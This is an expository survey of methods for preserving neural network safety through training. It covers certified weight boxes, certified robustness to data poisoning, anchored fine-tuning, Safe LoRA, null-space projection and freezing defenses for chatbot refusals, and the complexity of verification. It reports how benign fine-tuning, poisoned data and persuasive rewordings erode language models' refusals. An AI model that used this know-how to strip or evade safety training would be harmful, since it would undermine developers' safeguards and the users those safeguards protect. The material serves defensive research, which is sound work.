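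These results guarantee the accuracy of classifiers that read a language model's output vectors. The language models themselves never changed, so the experiments don't show that the method could preserve a chatbot's refusals during fine-tuning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually offer customers this protected fine-tuning. The developer would have to control the training, since a customer with direct access to the weights could skip the projection.

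### Agents that must avoid certain actions

Anisimov and colleagues use the same method for agents that learn from rewards. In each state, a network assigns a probability to every available action, and the agent takes the most probable one. The developer labels as unsafe every action that could lead directly to danger, and the specification requires the agent to choose a safe action in every state where an unsafe one exists. The method lists all of these states, so it needs no correction for sampling.

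The proof uses the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability is above M/(1 + M), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + M). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(1 + M), so the most probable action must be safe. With two safe actions, the total has to exceed ⅔. At a lower total, the most probable action may be safe or unsafe. For example, it is safe if the two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40. If those probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the most probable action is unsafe, even though the safe total has risen from 0.60 to 0.61.

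The experiments used two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. After learning one layout, the agent trained on another. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Environment | Training on the new layout | Old layout: states with a safe choice | Old layout: safe episodes | Old layout: reward | New layout: reward |
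|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | certified box | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple | certified box | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, keeping the weights inside the certified box preserved safety without reducing performance on the new task. On larger lakes, the agent was still perfectly safe in the old layout, but it did modestly worse in the new layout on the largest grid (64 squares).

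The Poisoned Apple results show how narrow the guarantee is. The agent's reward on the old layout fell from 1.96 before the update to 0.91 after it. The agent still avoided every poisoned apple, as the specification required, but it had lost much of its ability to collect the good ones. The certificate doesn't cover hazards in the new layout, and it requires a complete list of dangerous states and actions, which is easy to make for a small grid but not for conversations with a chatbot.

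### Bounding where poisoned data could lead

A box of weights can also contain every set of weights that training might produce. In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of the training data to make the finished network misbehave. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) compute a box that contains the final weights for every alteration the attacker is allowed to make. Their method proves that the weights stay in this box without forcing them to. If every network in the box gives the same answer to some input, no permitted attack can change that answer.

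The box starts as a single point, the initial weights. At each training step, the method uses interval arithmetic to bound the update for every weight vector in the box and every change the attacker is allowed to make to the batch, then moves the box's limits accordingly. The attacker may alter up to n examples in each batch by a limited amount. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must also cap each example's influence, or the box could grow without limit.

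A network with one weight shows why the box can grow much too fast. Suppose the network should predict a label y = 1, which the attacker can shift by up to 0.1. Each training step replaces w with

w + 0.1 · (y − w)

starting from w = 0. The step pulls w toward the label, so after 50 steps the possible values of w span less than 0.2. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of w as unrelated, just as it did for ReLU(wx) − ReLU(wx). The width of its interval therefore grows by 10% at every step, plus 0.02 for the uncertain label, and after 50 steps it is about 23.

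Useful guarantees therefore tend to require larger batches or shorter training. Larger batches help because a fixed number of altered examples has less influence on the average. In two of their experiments, Sosnin and colleagues trained the whole network on data they assumed to be clean, then fine-tuned only the dense layers on data that might be poisoned. One network classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal. Its fine-tuning batches contained 3,000 scans of a disease that was missing from the earlier training. The attacker could mislabel about 600 of these scans in each batch before the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. The other network, which predicted steering angles for a self-driving car, also improved with fine-tuning, but its guaranteed error grew with the number of labels the attacker could alter.

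On MNIST, the method never certified more than Deep Partition Aggregation, a defense that trains many networks on separate parts of the data and takes a vote, using 3,000 networks in this comparison. Computing the box usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, and it requires changing the training algorithm only if the attacker can insert arbitrary data.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to privacy and to removing a person's data from a trained model. It also obtained tighter boxes by using mixed-integer programming, which optimizes over yes-or-no choices and continuous quantities together.

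A follow-up paper, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026), avoids the loose boxes by describing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test in a single optimization problem. Solving it finds the most damaging permitted attack and proves that no other is worse. So far this works only for models with one linear layer, trained on at most a few hundred examples. On a dataset with 100 training examples, the solver found the exact answer within an hour only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. For larger attacks it still gave a valid bound. The earlier interval methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all the paper's experiments, partly because the datasets were so small. Both kinds of certificate assume fixed starting weights and a fixed order of the data, so a new random seed requires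 a new certificate.

### Staying close without a certificate

It is much cheaper to keep the weights near their starting values without checking what the nearby networks do. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, did this while training VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. Their training method tries random changes to the weights and combines those that score well into an update direction g. Anchored weight decay then pulls the weights back toward their starting values θ₀:

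θ_new = θ + αg − αλ(θ − θ₀)

α sets the size of the steps and λ the strength of the pull. If the length of g never exceeds Γ and αλ is at most 1, the weights always stay within Γ/λ of θ₀. Latif and colleagues used α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, and they selected the model after 150 updates. By then the distance could be at most 0.053Γ. Without the anchor, the limit would have been 0.075Γ, so the anchor reduced it by only about 30%. The difference grows with longer training because the limit without an anchor keeps rising.

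To turn this distance into a guarantee about behavior, Latif and colleagues assume that the rate of unsafe responses changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. The change in the unsafe rate is then at most LΓ/λ. But they estimate neither L nor Γ, so the formula doesn't give a number. General perturbation bounds for deep networks suggest that L may be very large. If L were 100 and the weights moved by 0.01, the bound would allow the unsafe rate to change by 100 percentage points, so it would rule nothing out. With greedy decoding, there may be no such L.

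Even a tight bound would preserve the starting model's faults along with its good behavior. VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful test requests before this training. Afterwards, the rate was 9.9% with the anchor and 13.8% with the same method without it. This suggests that the anchor helped, although only one model was trained with each method. Latif and colleagues present their formula as a statement about staying close to the starting model, and they explicitly say it is not a safety certificate.

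They also discuss a bound that measures the change in the model's responses directly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. It is the average of

ln(probability under the new model / probability under the old model)

over responses from the new model, and it is zero if the two models always give the same probabilities. If the divergence, averaged over some set of prompts, is at most D, the average unsafe rate on those prompts can differ by at most √(D/2). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, and it holds for any architecture without an unknown constant like L. It also allows large changes to weights that hardly affect the responses.

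For D = 0.02, the unsafe rate can change by at most 10 percentage points. But D measures the divergence over a complete response, so it adds up across tokens. An average divergence of 0.001 per token gives D = 1 for a response of 1,000 tokens, which raises the bound to 71 percentage points.

The bound applies only to the prompts and instructions for which someone has measured or limited the divergence. During training, Latif and colleagues put a safety prompt before every request, telling the model to refuse harmful ones. They removed it for testing because users of an openly available model may not include it. One of the methods they compared penalized KL divergence from the starting model, but only with the safety prompt present. A model could match the starting model exactly with that prompt (D = 0) and still answer every harmful request without it. Measuring the divergence without the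 safety prompt would extend the bound to average behavior over a chosen set of requests, but an attacker could still look for a request on which the two models differ.

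## Do frozen or protected subspaces preserve the safety training of language models?

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can undo much of this training even if the new data contains nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights, on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples. The share of harmful test requests that received an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

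If refusals depend on a small set of weights, or on a few directions in weight space (a "safety subspace"), a developer could protect those and let everything else change. There is some evidence of such dependence. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one model's refusals depended far more on a particular 3% of its weights than on a random 3%. Unlike a certified box of weights, a safety subspace comes without a proof that every model inside it behaves well.

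Most of the methods below build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs less memory than training all the weights. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct the weights after fine-tuning. Many developers of open models publish both a base model, which only continues text, and a chat version with safety training. For each layer, Safe LoRA computes the difference

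V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

It then projects the fine-tuning update ΔW onto the output directions that V can produce, and measures the cosine similarity between the original and projected updates. If the similarity is below a threshold, the projected update replaces the original. For example, if V can only produce outputs along (1, 0), an update with the single column (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). The similarity is 3/5 = 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.7, the projected update would replace the original.

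Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 harmless instruction-following examples. The model failed to refuse 3.0% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 86.7% after plain LoRA and 6.7% after Safe LoRA. The quality of its ordinary answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.31 before fine-tuning, 5.06 after plain LoRA and 5.62 after Safe LoRA. When they fine-tuned the model to summarize dialogues, applying Safe LoRA's projection to only 7 layers lowered the failure rate from 9.7% to 3.9% without making the summaries worse.

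Safe LoRA fails the containment test, at least for full fine-tuning, to which Hsu and colleagues also apply it. Its subspace contains −V, and adding −V to the aligned weights gives the unaligned model. V also includes everything else that chat training changed, such as how the model follows instructions, so it isn't specific to safety.

Another problem is that if V is square and invertible, it can produce every output direction, so an exact projection onto its directions changes nothing. The exact version did reduce harm in Hsu and colleagues' tests, so V was presumably not invertible there, or rounding affected the result. By default, they use a faster formula that multiplies the update by VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This formula also rescales the update, so it isn't a projection. If V is diagonal with entries 0.1 and 0.01, it multiplies the update's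 two components by about 0.1 and 0.001. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from undoing most of the fine-tuning in the selected layers.

### Null-space projection

Null-space projection constrains the update throughout training. The developer chooses a set of harmful reference prompts, runs the original model on them and records every vector that enters each layer. Fine-tuning may then change a layer only in ways that leave its output for those vectors unchanged.

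Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, use this in a method called GuardSpace. They arrange a layer's recorded inputs as the columns of a matrix X, compute C = XXᵀ, and find the directions that C maps to zero. These directions are perpendicular to every recorded input. P is the projection onto them. During fine-tuning, the layer computes

(W′ + BAP)x

where W′ is fixed and only A and B change. For any recorded input, Px = 0, so the output is W′x whatever values A and B take. W′ is chosen so that fine-tuning starts from the original model's outputs.

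Suppose a layer with two inputs and one output has the single reference input (1, 0). A weight update of (0, 5) adds 0 · 1 + 5 · 0 = 0 to the output for that input. For the input (1, 0.2), which a reworded prompt might produce, the same update adds 1. Nothing limits the size of the update either, and an update of (0, 500) would add 100.

The equation therefore guarantees unchanged outputs for one layer on a fixed list of inputs. This guarantee extends to the whole network if every trainable matrix has an exact projection of this kind. The first layer's outputs on the reference prompts then stay the same, so the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and the same holds for each later layer. A trainable layer without a projection can change the inputs to later layers. If it moves a later layer's reference input from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2), an update of (0, 5) to that later layer's weights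 shifts its output by 1, even though the update has no effect on the original reference input. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* derives its projection for the output matrix of each feedforward block, so its equation would no longer hold exactly if fine-tuning also changed the attention weights. The paper also adds a separate constraint on activations.

Even an unbroken chain fixes only the scores for the first token of the reply to each reference prompt. The tokens of the reply produce further vectors, which aren't in X unless the developer recorded replies as well as prompts.

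The projection may also have to be approximate. GuardSpace uses 520 reference prompts, and even at ten tokens each, they would give a layer 5,200 input vectors. Many of Llama-2-7B's layers take inputs of 4,096 numbers. If the recorded vectors span that whole space, only P = 0 satisfies the equation and the layer can't learn anything. A usable method then has to ignore directions in which the recorded inputs vary only slightly. With reference inputs of (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), for example, it could allow updates along (−0.005, 1). An update of length 5 in this direction changes the two outputs by −0.025 and 0.025, and one of length 500 changes them by −2.5 and 2.5.

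GuardSpace nevertheless worked well in tests on harmful prompts that the method had not used. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe responses to 2.4% of harmful prompts. Training on clean math data raised this rate to 8.8% with plain LoRA but only to 2.8% with GuardSpace. When 10% of the training data was unsafe, the rate was 56.0% with LoRA and 3.6% with GuardSpace, and the model trained with GuardSpace also solved more of the math problems (28.0% against 23.8%).

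The unsafe rate fell from 24.8% with 120 reference prompts to between 4% and 6% with more than about 220. An exact projection would preserve the reference outputs equally well in both cases, so the improvement comes from better generalization to other prompts. Zhang and colleagues expect this generalization when the reference set covers enough kinds of harmful request, but the equation doesn't prove it.

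### Freezing weights, and changing coordinates first

GuardSpace also freezes the components of each weight matrix that respond most strongly to harmful prompts, and starts training from the ones that respond least. In the test with 10% unsafe data, this step alone reduced the unsafe rate only to 52.0%, from 56.0% with plain LoRA. Projection without this step reduced it to 5.2%, and the two together reduced it to 3.6%.

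A frozen weight can lose its effect without changing. Suppose a network computes its refusal score as

r = w · (ux) + vx

with w = 2, u = 1 and v = 0, so r = 2x. A developer freezes w because it carries the refusal signal. If training changes u to 0, the frozen weight no longer receives any signal, and r = 0. If training instead changes v to −3, the new term overrides the frozen one, and r = −x.

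*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* tested weight freezing on a safety-tuned version of Llama-2-7B. After ordinary fine-tuning on a new task, four kinds of harmful prompt succeeded 54% of the time on average. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the weights, chosen for their relevance to safety, lowered the success rate to 34%, 21% and 18%.

The paper's own method, WSR-Tune, expresses the weights in different coordinates before freezing any of them. Suppose a layer has the weights (2, 2) and harmful prompts always produce the input (1, 1), for which the output is 4. Freezing the first weight doesn't protect this output, because changing the second to −2 makes it 0. But the same weights can be written as 2 × (1, 1) + 0 × (1, −1). Freezing the coefficient of (1, 1) keeps the output at 4 however the other coefficient changes.

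To find suitable coordinates, WSR-Tune records each layer's inputs while the model processes harmful prompts paired with refusals. It computes the directions in which these inputs are largest, as in null-space projection, and rewrites the weight matrix in terms of them, which doesn't change the layer's outputs. It then uses gradients to estimate how strongly each new coefficient affects the refusals, freezes the top 10%, and fine-tunes the rest. Freezing every coefficient for a direction would give the same kind of guarantee as null-space projection, but WSR-Tune chooses coefficients one at a time, so it may freeze a direction's effect on some neurons but not others.

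In the test with the safety-tuned model, WSR-Tune lowered the average success rate to 15% by freezing 10% of the coefficients, slightly below the rate from freezing half of the original weights. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on GSM8K, it reduced the success rate from 20.8% to 6.9%, while math accuracy fell from 41.2% to 39.0%. Most of this reduction in the success rate didn't depend on the new coordinates, since using the same kind of importance estimate to freeze weights in the original coordinates gave a rate of 9.2% and an accuracy of 40.4%.

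Other ways of choosing what to freeze did worse than no protection. SN-Tune, which freezes neurons that seem important for safety, ended with a rate of 27.2% on the same model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it reached 54.4%, compared with 9.3% for unrestricted fine-tuning. The methods used different learning rates, so freezing may not fully explain these results.

### Do safety and usefulness need different directions?

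These methods work best if fine-tuning can teach a new task without using the directions that safety depends on. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. Like Hsu and colleagues, they subtracted each base model's weights from those of its chat version. They then ranked the directions in the difference by how much chat training had changed the weights along them. They built a second set of directions by training the base models only on safe responses.

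Next, they fine-tuned the models on math problems, on harmful material, or on a mixture that was 80% math and 20% harmful. A parallel projection kept only the part of the update in the top-ranked directions, and an orthogonal projection removed that part. As controls, they repeated the projections with randomly selected directions from the same ranking and with directions from a random matrix. A language model scored the answers to harmful prompts from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

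The top directions contained about the same share of the harmful updates as of the useful ones, and no more of either than random directions did. If the top directions specifically stored safety, one would expect them to contain more of the harmful updates. However, changes in the top directions generally had a larger effect on behavior than changes in random ones. After math training, keeping the changes in the top directions gave better math results than keeping those in the same number of random directions, and after harmful training, it gave more harmful answers.

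The table shows the results of training on the mixture and keeping half of the directions. Each cell gives accuracy on math problems, followed by the harmfulness score.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Random half kept | Top half kept | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 52%, 1.68 | 55%, 1.80 | 60%, 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61%, 1.47 | 64%, 1.57 | 65%, 1.69 | 73%, 1.99 |
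| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74%, 1.30 | 75%, 1.48 | 75%, 1.60 | 81%, 1.96 |

(The paper discusses orthogonal projections at this point, but the table's caption calls them parallel, and its scores rise as the number of directions grows, as they should when the update keeps those directions.)

Usefulness and harmfulness generally rose together. The 7B model is a partial exception, because the top half made it more harmful than the random half did but no better at math. Orthogonal projection didn't separate usefulness from harmfulness either. Removing the top directions reduced math accuracy faster than removing random ones did, but harmfulness fell at about the same rate in both cases.

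Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. If safety had its own subspace, the updates from chat training and harmful training should overlap strongly, because both would act on that subspace, in opposite ways. But in the chat models, the harmful update overlapped most with the useful one. In the models trained only on safe responses, the safety and useful updates overlapped most.

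These findings count most directly against Safe LoRA, which uses the same difference between chat and base models and also projects a finished update. They are less relevant to null-space projection, because GuardSpace restricts which inputs an update can respond to, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues restrict which outputs it can change. GuardSpace also applies its constraint throughout training, so the model may still learn the task using the remaining directions. Removing a forbidden direction after training also removes anything the model learned about the task in that direction.

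One of their experiments is relevant to null-space projection. The internal activations produced by math prompts and harmful prompts overlapped more than chance would predict. In some models, they overlapped more than the activations from two sets of harmful prompts did. Protecting the harmful inputs exactly would therefore also block some directions that are useful for math. GuardSpace's results on GSM8K suggest that enough directions remained for that task.

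### Can training bend toward the safety directions?

Springer and colleagues argue that an update can damage safety even if it starts out perpendicular to every direction that matters for it. They model training as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously against the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss:

dθ/dt = −g(θ)

As the weights move, the gradient changes too. Differentiating once more gives the acceleration, −∇g · dθ/dt = ∇g · g, where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Starting from the aligned weights θ*, the displacement after a short time t is therefore

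θ(t) − θ* = −t · g + (t²/2) · ∇g · g + terms of order t³

If g is initially perpendicular to the safety subspace, the first term doesn't move the weights within that subspace, but the second may. If the acceleration has a component of size γ in the subspace, the weights move about γt²/2 within it.

To turn this drift into a loss of safety, Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses. They assume that the aligned model already matches the ideal responses perfectly. Any small change to the weights can then only make safety worse, and the loss starts out proportional to the square of the drift. If λ is the smallest curvature within the subspace, the loss is at least

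(λ/2) · (γt²/2)² = λγ²t⁴/8

to leading order. Doubling the training time doubles t, so it multiplies the loss by 16. (The paper's formal definition of γ already includes the curvature, so λ doesn't appear separately in its proof.)

For example, let a be a weight for the new task and s a weight for safety, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be −a − as. At the start, changing s has no effect on this loss, so the gradient points only along a. But once a is positive, raising s also lowers the loss. After a short time t, a is about t and s is about t²/2, which is 0.005 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2. Doubling the time therefore makes the drift in s four times as large, and the damage to safety, which grows with the square of that drift, 16 times as large.

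The argument requires safety to be sensitive to only a few directions, the initial gradient to be nearly perpendicular to them, and γ to be positive. Springer and colleagues call this combination the Alignment Instability Condition. They didn't measure γ for any language model because the calculation would take too much compute.

The proof that the loss grows with t⁴ also has a gap. It bounds the loss from below by a multiple of γ²t⁴ minus an error of order t³. When t is small, t³ is much larger than t⁴. If the coefficients of t⁴ and t³ are both 1 and t = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.00000001 − 0.000001, which is negative, so it proves nothing. The t⁴ law might still hold under stronger assumptions that remove the t³ error.

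The theorem concerns ordinary gradient flow that merely starts perpendicular to the safety subspace, so it doesn't cover defenses that project every update. In the example with a and s, a defense that removes the s component at every step keeps s at 0. Springer and colleagues argue that a fixed projection will still fail eventually because the sensitive directions turn as the weights change. This is plausible. If the directions turn at a steady rate, moving a distance t in a direction that was harmless at first can have an effect proportional to t², which again gives a loss of order t⁴. But the paper's mathematical treatment of turning directions also assumes that training is unprojected.

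An exact null-space projection protects its reference inputs from the effects of curvature, because BAPx = 0 for updates of any size, but it offers no such protection for any other inputs.

The experiments support parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues used 100 safe responses to estimate the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a model's probabilities change when its weights move in each direction. Most of the sensitivity was in a few directions. Some of this concentration is automatic, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has rank at most 100. They also calculated how much each fine-tuning update overlapped with the sensitive directions, for two small models and seven datasets. Larger overlaps mostly went with more harmful behavior under full fine-tuning, but the relationship was unclear under LoRA.

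The damage to safety varied widely. Full fine-tuning on 100 math problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, but raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, the LLaMA model scored 1.10 after training on the same problems, so this amount of training didn't always degrade safety. None of the experiments measured how the damage grows over time or tested a projection method.

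### Evidence that the damage is in the late layers

Guo and colleagues argue instead that the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but that changes in its last layers keep this recognition from leading to a refusal.

They first measured the sharpest curvature of the refusal probabilities in each layer. After they fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless examples, this curvature fell in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the final layer. The corresponding increase for answers to science questions was only 1.2-fold.

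They then used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of words that begin a refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher.

For a causal test, they copied the internal state after a chosen layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the reply begins. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original gap between refusal and compliance scores. This figure should be high wherever the damage is, because only a normalization step and the output matrix come after the final layer. Copying the state after earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it means that the later layers still pushed the fine-tuned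 model toward compliance.

The ease of recovery supports their account better. Before the harmless fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues had given some models extra safety training that reduced their unsafe rate to zero. In one of these models, fine-tuning raised the rate to 59.6%, but starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced it to 2.1%. In another, the same phrase reduced it from 85.7% to 34.9%. Further training on just 10 safety examples brought the rate back to zero. A model that had lost all ability to recognize harmful requests would be unlikely to recover so quickly.

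This is compatible with the results of Ponkshe and colleagues. Refusals may depend heavily on a few directions in the last layers that useful tasks also need. Guo and colleagues recommend protecting the late layers directly but don't test a method that does so. Freezing the late layers wouldn't guarantee refusals, because changes to the earlier layers could still alter the inputs to the frozen ones.

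Guo and colleagues also found that LoRA's protection weakened as the training data grew. With LoRA, the unsafe rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 2.4% after training on 100 harmless examples and 44.8% after 5,000. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose only from 4.5% to 9.1%. LoRA limits the rank of an update but not its size, so longer training can move the weights further in the permitted directions.

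Their full fine-tuning was unusually destructive, so their results may overstate how fragile safety is under more careful training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the score of about 25% expected from guessing.

### What a low unsafe rate establishes

Published comparisons of these defenses often disagree. In the retest by Zhang and colleagues, Safe LoRA and plain LoRA gave identical results on clean math data, with 8.8% unsafe responses and 24.6% accuracy, probably because Safe LoRA's similarity threshold never triggered a projection. When 10% of the data was unsafe, Safe LoRA lowered the rate of unsafe responses only from 56.0% to 36.0%.

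Another method, AsFT, reduced harmful answers in two comparisons but greatly lowered math accuracy in one of them. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes it as keeping the update at each training step in line with the safety subspace. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues with 10% unsafe data, AsFT lowered the unsafe rate to 14.4% and solved slightly more math problems than plain LoRA. In the tests of WSR-Tune, it lowered the success rate of harmful prompts from 20.8% to 5.3% but cut math accuracy from 41.2% to 19.7%. The tests used different data, training settings and measures of harm. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether answers were unsafe, while the tests of WSR-Tune counted a harmful prompt as successful unless the reply began with a phrase from a list of refusals.

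GuardSpace's low unsafe rates are good evidence that projection helps, because they held for three models and for prompts outside the reference set. But they are averages over test prompts, and an attacker can choose prompts that are more likely to work. If a model answers none of 520 randomly chosen prompts unsafely, one can be 95% confident that its unsafe rate is below 0.6% only for prompts from the same source. Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned with WSR-Tune, refused every request in a standard set of harmful requests when asked directly, but persuasive rewordings succeeded 18% of the time.

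## Are these limits fundamental, or limits of present methods?

Some of the obstacles in the previous sections follow from theorems, so no future software will remove them, although they may matter only for unusual networks. Others come from how people currently build networks and bound their outputs. For chatbots, it is also difficult to state precisely what a proof should establish, which has to be done before anyone can attempt the proof.

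### Logic puzzles as networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a specification is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here is a counterexample. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast algorithm for one of them would solve every problem in NP quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

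The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to find true-or-false values that make every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not C" as 1 − C. If the three entries of a clause are q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes the clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

Each clause has the value 1 if at least one of its three entries is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output is the sum of these values, so with n clauses it equals n exactly when all of them are true. The specification "the output is at most n − 1" therefore has a counterexample exactly when the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier would solve 3-SAT quickly.

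The inputs must be 0 or 1 for this to work, but a specification normally allows a range of values. Katz and colleagues added neurons that were meant to force every input close to 0 or 1. But ½ also satisfies their condition, and setting every input to ½ makes every clause true. Requiring ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) = ½ does work, because for x between 0 and 1, this holds only at 0 and 1.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the original proof. They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. Even a very strict constraint on weights may therefore not make verification any easier.

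A counterexample is a short proof that a network is unsafe. But unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt, no certificate format can provide a short, quickly checkable proof of safety for every safe network.

Restricting a network's shape makes verification easier only in extreme cases. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of its input space, so a simple verifier can check the pieces one by one. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, there can be about n^(hd) pieces. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons, that is about 10,000 pieces with two inputs and 10²⁰ with ten. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no method is much faster in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. If the network can be arbitrarily deep, verification is NP-hard even with a single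 input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that verifying narrow networks becomes intractable at essentially the width where the networks become expressive.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that certifying a region of weights is harder still. Without a nonlinear σ, a network with fixed weights is a single linear formula and is easy to verify. But if each weight may vary within a small interval, the uncertain weights of successive layers multiply each other. Finding a violation is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers, a problem at least as hard as any in NP and probably harder. Finding a violation stays this hard even when the intervals shrink in proportion to a fixed power of the network's size. Unless these problems turn out to be easy, no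 fast method for certifying such intervals of weights can be exact on every network.

### Finding the steepest slope

The exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute for a similar reason. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the slope when it is active. If two neurons add (3, 0) and (−2, 2), the slope has length 3 when only the first is active, 2.8 when only the second is, and 2.2 when both are, so the Lipschitz constant is 3. With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ combinations. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that finding the combination with the longest slope is NP-hard.

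Approximating the answer can also be hard. Froese and colleagues report that with two hidden layers, getting within a constant factor of the true value is NP-hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves, under a standard assumption, that no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee a tight estimate.

These theorems don't explain all of the looseness seen in practice. Scaman and Virmaux trained a ten-layer network with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. The product of its layer norms was 19,248, and their improved method lowered the bound to 2,463. But the steepest slope they found on a grid of inputs was only 17.1. A fine grid covers a two-dimensional input space well, so the true constant is probably close to that, though the search doesn't prove it. The product bound was about 1,100 times this estimate, even though the network was small enough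 for a simple search to estimate the constant well. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, their method reduced the bound from 36 million to 5.5 million, but nobody knew how close that was to the true constant.

### Are trained networks hard cases?

Verification is NP-complete, so no verifier can be fast, sound and conclusive on every network unless NP-complete problems have a fast algorithm. This result doesn't determine how long a verifier needs for a particular trained network. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, so the formula above allows about 10⁵¹ pieces. Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of these networks, because most neurons never required a case split.

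Some networks are hard to verify exactly even without finely tuned weights, which training might rarely produce. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that some hard networks stay hard when every weight and bias receives random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The original weights lie between −1 and 1.

The proof uses formulas with m clauses that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. Soltanalian encodes each formula as a network whose highest output is m/3 if there is a solution and at most 0.3m if there isn't. A threshold halfway between m/3 and 0.3m is about 0.017m from each. On average, the noise moves the output by no more than about 0.009m, so it almost never changes the correct answer. A verifier that was fast on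 average over the noise would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

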